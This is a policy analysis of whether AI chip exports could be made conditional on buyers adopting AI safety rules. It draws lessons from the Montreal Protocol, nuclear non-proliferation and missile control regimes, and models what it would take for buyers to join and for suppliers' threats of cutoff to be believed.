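The State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries, in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Countries that sign its declaration agree to cooperate on investment and on protecting sensitive technology. The declaration doesn't promise chips to governments that pass particular laws. Singapore was among the first to sign, and eleven months later BIS put it on the list of countries with a high risk of diversion.

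The American AI Exports Program began with an order from President Trump in July 2025. Groups of American companies propose packages of chips, models and applications for sale abroad, and the government helps finance and promote the ones it chooses. The companies have to explain how they will keep the systems secure, and they still need any export licence the law requires. These conditions apply to the sellers, so a foreign government can buy a package without changing how it regulates AI.

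### Whether any state has had to adopt safety rules

None of these measures required a state to adopt AI safety rules to get chips. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because the measures set out their conditions and the United States had no obvious reason to hide a safety commitment it had won. A private understanding with a Gulf government might go beyond the public terms. But when American officials explained why the UAE deserved better treatment, they cited defence, commerce and export controls, and they would probably have mentioned AI regulation if the UAE had promised any.

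Singapore shows that careful conduct doesn't earn chips either. Its government has worked with Norway and Finland on proposals for reporting safety incidents, and in October 2026 it signed an agreement with Anthropic for technical exchanges with the country's AI safety institutions. A month later, Singaporean companies needed licences for chips. Nothing in the published review factors would let BIS count the safety work in Singapore's favour.

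Adding a safety condition looks easier in practice than it did in 2024, when O'Keefe and Belfield wrote their proposals. BIS already varies its terms by country and sets expiry dates on some approvals. It also requires exporters to collect evidence from their customers, and if a data centre refuses to provide any, BIS counts the refusal against it. An exporter that has to ask a data centre who its customers are could also ask whether the largest of them have reported their training runs to a regulator. The Chip Security Act would add regular checks on where the chips are.

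BIS officials can tell whether a customer has a Chinese parent company, but they would need an agreed standard, and probably help from a government AI institute, to judge whether a country's testing rules are any good. They would also need political backing to refuse chips to a friendly country that guarded them well but did not regulate AI.

The exemptions are a more awkward problem. The approved list for the UAE includes OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and American companies can also take chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent diversion to China, because Washington can watch American companies more easily. A safety condition with the same exemptions would apply to local banks and cloud companies but not to most frontier AI developers.

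## Has conditional supply worked for other technologies?

No state has yet had to adopt AI safety rules to get chips, so the evidence on such bargains has to come from other technologies. Suppliers have required commitments in exchange for access to ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear technology and missiles. The ozone bargain worked very well. Scholars still disagree about whether the nuclear bargain helped, and the missile bargain mostly persuaded governments that already had other reasons to agree.

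### The ozone bargain

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that were once used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosols and clean circuit boards. They also destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998, and they later agreed to ban them. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply.

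The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. The original *Article 4*, published by UNEP, required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, but it barred only developing-country members from exporting to them. The amended article, also published by UNEP, extended the export ban to every member from 1993. Members also banned imports from non-members of some products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

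The parties to the Montreal Protocol also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which would have covered much of the electronics trade. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains why they dropped the idea in 1993. Some products kept traces that were very expensive to detect, and others kept none. Customs officers would have the same trouble enforcing the ban Trager and colleagues suggest on goods designed with uncertified AI.

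Members could still trade with a country that had not joined if their meeting found that it obeyed the same limits and had supplied the data to show it. This passes two of the tests of a genuine offer, because the terms were public and any state could meet them.

In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to cover poorer members' extra costs of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. Rich countries provide most of the money. The fund began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and members set aside another $80 million in case India and China joined the protocol. Rich and poor countries each have seven seats on the committee that approves projects.

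Rich members could also produce CFCs at up to 15 percent above their own limits to supply poorer members. This was meant to keep those countries supplied without encouraging them to build their own factories. A chip club would have the same reason to keep its members well supplied.

#### Did trade or money bring countries in?

The order of events suggests the money was decisive for the largest developing countries. The trade restrictions were in the treaty from 1987, but very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990. India and China said they would join only if they got enough financial help. Membership rose quickly once the Fund existed.

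South Korea's decision to join the treaty suggests the opposite. Its factories met 36 percent of its demand for the chemicals in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. The first estimates of the cost of switching were much higher than what the Fund was likely to pay. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European buyers. It joined in 1992. In 1993, members abandoned part of that threat, the ban on goods made with CFCs, as unworkable.

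India had planned to expand its CFC industry, but it signed the Montreal Protocol in 1992 in response to a shrinking export market and members' promises of payment, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the Fund and the trade measures, and that they reinforced each other. Once the Fund had brought in India and China, the market left to outsiders was so small that nearly every other country did better by joining. Routledge (1996), summarising an early study, says the trade measures played a significant part in attracting signatories. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, uses ratification dates to estimate how each country's decision affected the others', and also argues that the trade measures promoted full participation.

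In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the payments fully covered poor countries' costs of joining, while the trade restrictions penalized those that stayed out. The payments also made the threat of restrictions look fair, since no country would be punished for being unable to afford to join.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that members never had to carry out the threat to cut off trade. Outsiders believed the threat because members would have gained by acting on it. A member that gave up CFCs would have lost business to outsiders that kept producing them, and cutting off trade would have stopped the loss. A chip supplier, by contrast, loses business by cutting off trade.

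#### Where the substitutes came from

A common explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success is that industry already had replacements for CFCs. If so, the treaty required little and is weak evidence about harder cases. Dugoua (2023) tested this explanation in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 likely substitutes. She compared these counts with those for a group of other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone.

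Hardly anyone was publishing or patenting work on the substitutes before 1987. Relative to the comparison group, patents then rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent. A second method, which built a closer statistical match for the substitutes, gave smaller rises of 135 and 180 percent. Patents climbed gradually from 1989 instead of jumping as soon as governments signed the treaty, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions until a treaty made them valuable.

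The treaty therefore seems to have caused much of the research that made compliance affordable. Its first target was modest enough for industry to accept, and each improvement in the substitutes made a stricter target easier to negotiate. This is a reason to start a chip club with light duties, as Belfield suggests, provided they are strict enough to make companies work on better safety methods.

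It also helped that the companies selling CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls this partly a happy coincidence. American producers already expected strict rules at home, so they wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules, and a worldwide ban would create customers for their new products. Rabe (2026) notes that some were already securing patents on the next generation of chemicals.

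A refrigerator factory that found a new coolant advanced the goal of the Montreal Protocol, but a state that finds a substitute for Nvidia's chips escapes the chip club's rules. The nearest equivalent to a new coolant would be a cheap way to make powerful AI systems safe, which would lower the cost of obeying the rules.

#### Results and enforcement

Dugoua calculates that production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within about a decade. The cuts came first in rich countries. Between 1986 and 1994, the European Union reduced its use of CFCs and related fire-fighting chemicals by 88 percent, while China's use nearly doubled and India's nearly tripled, as the treaty allowed. Every country had ratified the treaty by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

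Members treated one another much more gently than they treated outsiders. Russia, one of the largest producers, was in breach in 1996, but the other members did not cut off its trade. They recommended more international aid to help it phase out the chemicals, and noted that it had limited its own exports. In 1997 members required one another to license all imports and exports of the chemicals, but rejected a proposal to stop trading with members that failed to do so.

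CFC smuggling became a serious problem as legal supplies shrank. The OECD cites an estimate of 20,000 tonnes smuggled a year, much of it to service old refrigerators and air conditioners. Dealers could pass off new CFCs as recycled ones, which the limits didn't cover.

The treaty could still work despite both problems because a late or partial phase-out does only some extra damage to the ozone layer. A chip club could not be as patient with a member like Russia if it feared that a single AI system could cause a catastrophe.

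### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear suppliers offered the same technology they worried about, so their bargain is a closer match for chips. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology through an international agency, under a policy known as Atoms for Peace. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which several AI proposals draw on, turned the idea into a general exchange when it took effect in 1970.

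Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons promised never to build any. Article III requires them to accept safeguards, under which the IAEA tracks their nuclear material and inspects their sites to check that none goes into weapons. It also forbids members to sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge.

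The rule for sellers required safeguards on what the supplier sold, but not on the buyer's other facilities. A country outside the treaty could import a reactor, accept inspections of it, and run a weapons programme at other sites. This gap lasted more than twenty years, until the main exporters, through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began in 1992 to insist on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear sites.

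#### Reactors as a reason to join

Some states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to get reactors. South Korea ratified it in 1975, after Canada made ratification a condition of selling it a power reactor. It also gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, under heavy American pressure that included threats to the financing of its reactors. South Korea also depended on the United States for its defence, so it stood to lose more than reactors.

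North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union required it to do so before it would supply power reactors. The reactors never arrived, so there was no supply to cut off when North Korea broke its promise. It made plutonium in a small reactor it had built itself, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Elsewhere, rival suppliers weakened the threat of a cutoff. The United States stopped sending fuel to the American-built reactors at Tarapur in India after a 1978 US law required safeguards on all Indian nuclear facilities. France took over the supply in the early 1980s, and China and Russia later sold India fuel for the same plant, so India kept the reactors running without accepting the American terms.

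#### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even help that suppliers thought harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors, raised the risk, because it left countries with knowledge and equipment that made a bomb cheaper to build.

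In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving help from the IAEA itself with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that produce and process reactor fuel, were more likely to have weapons programmes. This is the more troubling result for a club, because that help is part of the reward promised in the treaty.

Help can raise a country's risk of starting a weapons programme and still leave that risk small. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a programme without help, and that help triples it. Over thirty years, the chance would be about 3 percent without help and about 9 percent with it. More than nine in ten recipients would not start a programme in that time, but with a hundred recipients the suppliers would have caused about six extra programmes.

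There are good reasons to doubt that civilian nuclear help caused the weapons programmes. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a strong motive to ask for civilian help first, so the ambition could explain both the help and the programme. Very few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can change the statistical results. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) attributes the danger mainly to sensitive assistance, such as plants for making weapons-grade material, rather than to ordinary civilian cooperation.

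Nicholas Miller goes further in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding the link between nuclear power and weapons overstated. A power programme does make a bomb easier to build, but it also draws foreign attention, so others are more likely to notice a secret weapons effort. And it gives the country more to lose from sanctions, since its reactors may depend on foreign fuel and parts.

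The treaty's promises may have restrained states even if its rewards made them more capable of building nuclear weapons. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for the fact that states with no interest in these weapons are the most likely to sign, and still found that membership made states less likely to pursue them. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American security guarantees and pressure on allies also account for some of the difference.

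This record is a reason for a club to be selective about what it supplies. A country that runs a power reactor on imported fuel gets electricity and has a reason to stay on good terms with its supplier, but a plant that makes the fuel would make it independent. Chipmaking machines resemble the fuel plant. AI chips fall between the two, because they keep working without further supplies but go out of date within a few years.

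#### The exemption for India

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. India tested again in 1998. A rule the group adopted in 1992 barred its members from selling India reactors or fuel unless India opened all its nuclear sites to inspection, which would have meant giving up its weapons.

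In 2005 the United States agreed to seek an exception for India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules. In return, India offered to separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones, place 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and continue its voluntary halt to testing. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted. The group decides by consensus, so any of them could have blocked the exception, but under strong American pressure they all accepted it in September 2008.

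India got most of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers its members while keeping its nuclear weapons. Supporters of this arrangement could point to real gains, since more of India's reactors came under inspection and the country tightened its export controls. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. Russia and France were keen to sell India reactors, and American companies also hoped to sell them.

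China soon tested the rule too. News emerged in 2010 that it would build two more reactors in Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the treaty. China said an agreement it made before joining the group in 2004 covered the reactors. Other members disputed this but did not stop the sale.

No state left the treaty over the exemption, so the damage was smaller than some critics feared. But outsiders learned that a large, friendly country with a valuable market could wait for better terms. Under the test for joining used earlier, that makes staying out more attractive. A chip club would be tempted to make a similar exception for any big buyer whose friendship mattered more to the United States than its AI rules did.

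### The missile bargain

In 1987, seven exporting countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement under which members restrict sales of missiles and related technology. The limits are tightest on rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. They also affect space programmes, because a rocket that launches satellites can carry a warhead.

Membership does not entitle a state to buy anything. In 1993 the Clinton administration said it would consider selling controlled items to members for peaceful space launches, but only case by case, and would not encourage new launch programmes. Governments that gave up missiles for membership therefore had no promise that they could buy these items in return.

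| Country | What it gave up | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | The Condor II missile, in the early 1990s | Membership in 1993; NASA launches for four satellites between 1996 and 2011 |
| South Africa | A space rocket that could have served as a long-range missile, in 1993 | Membership in 1995; a NASA launch for a small satellite in 1999 |
| Brazil | Missile exports, but not its space rocket | Membership in 1995; little help with the rocket |
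| Russia | The transfer of rocket-engine technology to India, in 1993 | Commercial launches for Western customers; about $400 million for joint work with NASA |

Argentina benefited most clearly from space cooperation, although its first satellite failed to separate from the rocket. Even so, it had stronger reasons to give up its missile project. The country was short of money, and President Menem wanted American investment and firmer control over the air force, which ran the project. South Africa's government was leaving apartheid behind and had already dismantled its nuclear weapons, so it had little use left for an expensive rocket. Space cooperation probably made both governments' decisions easier to defend at home, but it is hard to argue that it caused them.

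Brazil did worse. Its rocket never reached orbit, and an explosion on the launch pad in 2003 killed 21 people. An agreement signed in 2000 would have let American companies use Brazil's launch site, but it barred Brazil from spending the income on its own rockets, and the Brazilian Congress would not approve it. Brazil and the United States reached a new agreement only in 2019.

The Russian bargain was the most businesslike. Russia gave up a particular sale in return for contracts worth more. A chip club might similarly have to compensate the Netherlands or Japan for lost orders. India, the buyer, still developed the engine technology itself and flew it successfully in 2014, about two decades after the deal. In 2016 India joined the missile regime without giving up its missiles.

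North Korea and Iran, whose missiles worried the members most, never took up the offer. They had strong military reasons to want missiles, and a few satellite launches could not compensate them for giving missiles up. A training limit would face the same problem with any state that saw frontier AI as essential to its security.

### What the successes had in common

The bargains worked best when five conditions held, and chips meet only some of them.

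| Condition | Ozone | Nuclear | Missiles | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers act together | Yes | Often not | Partly | Mostly, because American law covers most of the supply |
| Members gain by excluding outsiders | Yes | No | No | No |
| The reward doesn't add to the danger | Yes | Only for some technology | Yes, for launch services | Only for some uses |
| Someone pays the costs of giving up the technology | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | Only in some proposals |
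| The commitment costs the buyer little | Yes, once substitutes improved | Varies | Yes, where missiles had lost their purpose | For safety rules, but not for training limits |

Chips compare best with other technologies on control of supply. India found another country to fuel its reactors, but a state that loses access to Nvidia's chips has no comparable foreign supplier. That advantage will last only while China's chips remain well behind Nvidia's.

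It is harder to fix the problem that members have no incentive to exclude outsiders, because no club design can make refusing a sale profitable. Members could also ban imports from outsiders, as the ozone treaty does, but probably only imports of AI services and products that contain AI.

Members have more choice about the reward, because they can provide the benefits of a technology without handing over the technology itself. NASA launched Argentina's satellites without teaching Argentina to build the rocket, and a foreign company can fuel a reactor without selling the plant that makes the fuel. This is another reason for a club to rent out computing power instead of shipping chips. The ozone treaty also paid poorer members' costs and gave them half the seats on the committee that spent the money. Only some of the chip proposals come close to matching those terms.

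## Would outsiders believe the offer and the threat?

Members of the ozone treaty never had to carry out their threat to cut off trade with outsiders, because everyone could see that the members would gain by doing it. A chip club would lack that advantage, so it would have to convince other governments that any state refusing its terms will get no chips and that any state accepting them will keep getting chips.

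The earlier test for joining took the threat for granted. To drop that assumption, let q be the chance that suppliers really do withhold chips from a state that refuses. Joining then pays if

(q − r)pV − rL > C

As before, V is what the chips are worth, p is the share of that value that exclusion removes, r is the chance that an obedient member loses its supply anyway, L is the extra loss if it does, and C is the cost of obeying. The new term, q − r, is how much obeying reduces a state's chance of losing its chips. If suppliers are as likely to cut off an obedient state as a defiant one, q − r is zero and joining isn't worthwhile, however valuable the chips are.

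The table applies this to the invented country from earlier, for which V and L are each $10 billion, p is 0.7 and C is $1 billion. The country joins if the amount shown is above $1 billion.

| Chance that a refusing state goes without (q) | Members rarely lose supply (r = 0.05) | Members often lose supply (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.15bn, joins | $3.6bn, joins |
| 0.5 | $2.65bn, joins | $0.1bn, stays out |
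| 0.25 | $0.9bn, stays out | −$1.65bn, stays out |

A club with a dependable supply of chips needs only a fairly weak threat, because this country would join if it saw a 27 percent chance of exclusion. If the supply were undependable, the country would have to see about a 63 percent chance of exclusion before it joined.

### Who pays when a supplier withholds chips

Members of Nordhaus's carbon club profit from small tariffs, so outsiders have little reason to doubt that members would levy them. Pomerleau (2020), in *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club*, is less sure that members would profit, because their consumers would pay higher prices and outsiders might retaliate. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that the tariff fights that began in January 2018 had lowered American output by about 0.3 percent by 2020. Even so, producers who compete with imports would lobby for a tariff,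 whereas chipmakers would lobby against a ban on their own sales.

Those sales are large. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, $107.6 billion of it from data centres. TSMC's revenue from July to September was $46.7 billion, 68 percent of it from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. ASML's third-quarter sales were €11.7 billion.

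Suppose the club's rules made Nvidia refuse orders worth 5 percent of its data-centre revenue. If nobody else wanted the chips, it would lose $5.4 billion in sales each quarter, which is $4 billion in gross profit at its gross margin of about 75 percent. If other customers were waiting, it would sell the chips to them and lose almost nothing.

The threat to withhold chips is easier to believe while the shortage lasts, because other customers are waiting and suppliers would lose much less than their revenue suggests. *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that ASML expects its planned output for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, and that some buyers are already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030. *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (Mint, 2026) reports that Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for its next quarter,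 assuming no data-centre computing sales to China.

ASML has more to lose than Nvidia, because China still provides about a fifth of its business. International Business Times reports this as a share of total sales, which would be nearly €9 billion in 2026, while Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) reports it as a share of machine revenue alone, which would be less. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said Chinese companies would be much more motivated to build their own tools if they lost access to ASML's, but had a very long way to go. He was speaking to investors, so he had reason to play down a future competitor.

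While chips are scarce, the cheapest penalty would be for members to fill one another's orders first and sell outsiders only what is left. An outsider might then wait years for its chips. Because the suppliers would lose no revenue, the outsider would have little reason to think they were bluffing. But this works only while demand exceeds supply. If the AI boom faded, chipmakers would have spare capacity and would press their governments to let them sell to anyone. Outsiders that expected a slump might wait for it instead of joining.

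### Can the founders meet their own standard?

A chip club needs the United States as a member, because American law covers most of the supply chain. Climate negotiators could at least imagine a carbon club without it. A carbon club that required a price of $25 a ton would have had to exclude the United States, which has no national carbon price. The chip club's entry standard has to be one that the United States will meet, and there were four obvious candidates at the end of 2026.

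| Possible standard | What it asks of leading developers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US federal policy | No general duty to test frontier models; a Senate draft would add a duty of care | None yet |
| California's and New York's laws | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |
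| EU AI Act | Test the largest models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

The White House accord is the easiest to copy. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary accord in September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. If it were the standard, a foreign government could qualify for chips by persuading a few companies to sign a similar promise. That would be fair to the buyer but add little safety.

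The EU's AI Act requires the most. It already applies to American developers that offer their models in Europe, so adopting it as the standard would burden them less than it first appears. It would be harder politically, because US officials would be enforcing a rule that the EU wrote and could change. The EU has already loosened the Act once, in July 2026, when it postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay did not affect the duties on the largest models, which matter most to a chip club, but other governments will have noticed that the EU gives way when its own industry complains.

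The state laws are the most practical place to start. California's has been in force since January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027, so most leading American developers will already be publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. Other countries could copy these duties without a large regulator. But the federal government may abolish the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Senate draft would override them. The club could then be asking Malaysia to pass a law that the US government was trying to remove at home.

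The club could address the charge of hypocrisy by adopting a rule that it may demand of buyers only what every founder has already made law. Buyers would then know that the founders were living under the same terms. But the club could demand no more than the least strict founder's laws require, which would be almost nothing if that founder is the United States under current federal law.

A low common standard also creates a problem among the members. Menner, Reichert and Voßwinkel (2021) point out in *Climate Clubs: Chances and Pitfalls* that if the EU's carbon price is well above a club's minimum, polluting production can move from Europe to other members. A charge on outsiders' goods does not prevent this. AI developers could likewise move from a strict member to a lax one and keep their supply of chips.

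### How a club loses its penalty

The climate club that governments founded has no penalty. Governments dropped the features that Nordhaus thought essential in several stages. In August 2021 the German government proposed a club that might include the EU, the United States, Japan and China. It wanted a joint minimum carbon price, according to Menner and colleagues. In June 2022 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, endorsed an "open, cooperative" club consistent with international rules. By then, Courthouse News reported, the plan was for members to make their climate policies comparable so that they would not need climate tariffs on one another's goods.

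The G7's *Terms of Reference for the Climate Club* (2022) described the club as "open, cooperative and inclusive" and said it would support the Paris Agreement, the voluntary climate treaty of 2015. Members did not have to adopt a minimum carbon price or put a tariff on outsiders. Germany's economy and climate ministry (BMWK, 2022) presented the club as a forum to help heavy industry cut emissions and find markets for goods such as green steel.

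By the time the club fully opened in December 2023, 36 countries had joined. In Nordhaus's simulations, no region joined a club without a tariff, but joining would have required those regions to raise their carbon prices. The G7 avoided this problem by dropping both the carbon price requirement and the penalty for staying out. Olaf Scholz, then the German chancellor, wanted the club to be "a global undertaking", according to PBS's *G7 establishes global club to fight climate change* (2022), and a demanding entry rule would have excluded much of the world, including one of the G7's own members.

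The EU's carbon border charge has lasted better. It took effect on schedule in January 2026, although importers will not start paying until 2027. But the EU has made several concessions:

- In August 2025, in a joint statement with the United States, it promised to work on more flexible treatment, citing American worries about small and medium-sized businesses.
- In October 2025 it exempted importers that bring in less than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year. This freed about 90 percent of importers but kept about 99 percent of the emissions under the charge.
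- In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a power to suspend the charge on particular goods if it did serious harm to the EU market. Farmers were worried about fertiliser prices.
- In January 2026, in its trade deal with India, it promised India any flexibility that it gives to another country.

The 50-tonne exemption did very little harm to the climate and made the charge easier to run. The promises to the United States and India are more worrying for a club, because the EU made them to large partners with bargaining power. The promise to India also makes each later concession bigger, since the EU must give India whatever it gives another country.

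Chip controls are easier to weaken than a border charge. An importer's bill depends on a published formula, but officials decide on export licences case by case and usually in private, so they could treat a favoured buyer leniently without changing any rule. The nuclear suppliers also met in private, but their exception for India needed every member's agreement, and they published the result.

The EU charge survived because it was law, and only new legislation could weaken it. A chip club could use the same protection, in the form of a statutory trigger. It might work like this:

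1. An independent agency finds that a state has broken its safety commitments.
2. The state gets a fixed time, such as 90 days, to put things right.
3. If it fails, its chip licences lapse automatically.
4. Only a vote of the legislature can restore them early.

With a trigger, a friendly state's supporters have to win a vote to protect it, rather than officials having to find the courage to punish it.

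American law had a trigger of this kind for nuclear tests. When India and Pakistan tested bombs in May 1998, sanctions followed almost at once, including a ban on government credit for exports. American wheat farmers stood to lose sales to Pakistan, and by July Congress had exempted food. In October it let the president waive much of the rest. The trigger ensured that sanctions would start, but not that they would last once they hurt American sellers, as a chip cut-off also would.

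A nuclear test is also hard to dispute because seismographs around the world record it, whereas whether a country enforces its AI law properly is a matter of judgement. Governments that wanted to spare an offender would pressure the agency long before any vote.

### Terms that change after the buyer has committed

The United States told the UN in November 2019 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, which Pomerleau notes it could do without penalty. It rejoined in 2021 and announced a second departure in January 2025. Partners that had planned around American climate policy had to adjust three times in about five years.

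Chip policy has been no steadier. The government announced the Diffusion Rule's quotas and abandoned them within four months. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". It adds that each change disrupts industrial planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, the countries whose cooperation a club would need.

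Reversals hurt chip buyers more than they hurt parties to a climate treaty. A country that has installed wind turbines keeps the electricity if its partners leave the treaty, but a half-built data centre is worth little without chips. The supplier can then raise its demands, which economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose a state spends $10 billion on buildings and power lines and expects the chips to earn it $3 billion a year for five years. If the safety rules cost $0.5 billion a year, it gains $2.5 billion overall. But once it has spent the $10 billion, it would rather accept terms costing $2.9 billion a year than leave the buildings empty. A government that expects the terms to rise above $1 billion a year will not build at all.

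The American rule of November 2026 gives buyers some grounds for this fear. It applies to data centres that were already running, and, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS also made contestable claims about whether some of those centres' earlier business with Chinese customers had been legal. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, who had resigned four days before its release. Lawyers had long expected a rule like this, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content. Buyers abroad could still conclude that their access depended partly on events in the American news.

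The treatment of Singapore is the most discouraging example for a state wondering whether cooperation will be rewarded. Singapore had worked with American officials on an inspection at Megaspeed, the company under suspicion, in June 2025. On 17 November 2026, the day after the United States announced the licence requirement, the two governments acknowledged a "strong track record of cooperation", according to a Singaporean statement in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. But a licence requirement does not ban exports, and BIS was reacting to real evidence that chips and computing power were reaching Chinese companies through the region.

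Uncertainty over licences holds up investment even if every licence is eventually granted. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and much of it depends on future chip deliveries. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, says that lenders hold back when borrowers cannot say when their chips will arrive, and that some Malaysian deals had stalled even before the rule appeared. He expects new projects to be delayed by months, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*.

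A multi-year supply contract is the natural answer. It would fix the number of chips, the delivery dates and a complete list of conditions for, say, five years. It would also require compensation if the supplier stopped deliveries for any reason not on the list. The buyer could show the contract to its bank.

Nvidia can sign such a contract, but it can't promise an export licence, and a typical contract excuses the seller if the government refuses one. The American government would therefore have to make the promise itself, and a later Congress could still override it. The club would also be fixing its safety terms for five years, when they may be out of date within a year.

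A compromise would let the club change its terms at any time but apply the new ones only to chips it had not yet delivered. The state in the example could lose later orders but keep using the chips it already had on the terms it had accepted. The risk is that someone could train a dangerous model in a data centre full of older chips, under rules the club already knew were inadequate.

### One supplier that keeps selling

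If one member of a carbon club stops levying the tariff, the penalty on an outsider shrinks in proportion to how much that member buys from it. Suppose the club buys 80 percent of an outsider's exports and a member that buys 20 percent drops out. The outsider still faces the tariff on 60 percent of its exports, or three-quarters of the original penalty.

With chips, the effect of a defection depends on where in the supply chain it happens. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a country that controls a whole step can hold up everything after it. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, so the Netherlands could stop a state from building the most advanced kind of chip factory even if every other government wanted to help. But companies at the same step can replace one another. If Micron refused to sell high-bandwidth memory to an outsider but SK Hynix accepted the order, the American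 refusal would have no effect beyond the lost sale.

The club therefore needs unity most at the steps that several countries share, such as memory and the less specialised chipmaking tools, and least in chip design, where the main competitors are all American. This puts it in a better position than a carbon club, which depends on all of its large members, but the burden is uneven. Nvidia's forecast already leaves out China's data centres, so a new ban there would barely change its plans, while ASML could lose a fifth of its sales. The Dutch government might well question why it should accept that loss for a policy that the United States could reverse the next year.

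Suppliers would be more likely to act together if they decided jointly when to cut off a state. Joint decisions could also protect the buyer. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three suppliers has a 10 percent chance of wanting to cut off a state that has kept the rules, because of a quarrel or a mistake, and an 80 percent chance of wanting to cut off a state that has refused or broken them. If they judge independently, the chance of a cutoff in each case depends heavily on how many suppliers must agree.

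| Who must agree to a cut-off | Chance for a state that obeys | Chance for a state that doesn't | Gain from joining, before the cost of obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier alone | 10% | 80% | $3.9bn |
| Two of the three | 3% | 90% | $5.8bn |
| All three | 0.1% | 51% | $3.6bn |

The last column shows the test result for the same invented country, with these chances as r and q. A majority vote improves both the offer and the threat, because two suppliers are unlikely to make the same mistake. Unanimity makes members very safe but gives an offender's closest ally a veto. China would protect an ally in roughly this way under MIRI's draft treaty.

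The calculation depends on the suppliers judging independently. If South Korea and the Netherlands usually followed Washington's lead, as the reluctant nuclear suppliers did over India, three votes would be little better than one. American export law also reaches foreign factories, so the United States could cut off a state alone even after losing the vote. Congress would have to limit the president's licensing powers to prevent that, but in late 2026 it was trying to tighten the controls. Chatham House also favours shared controls, but warns that they last only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them, because American and Chinese companies own most AI infrastructure.

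### Safety terms as cover for other aims

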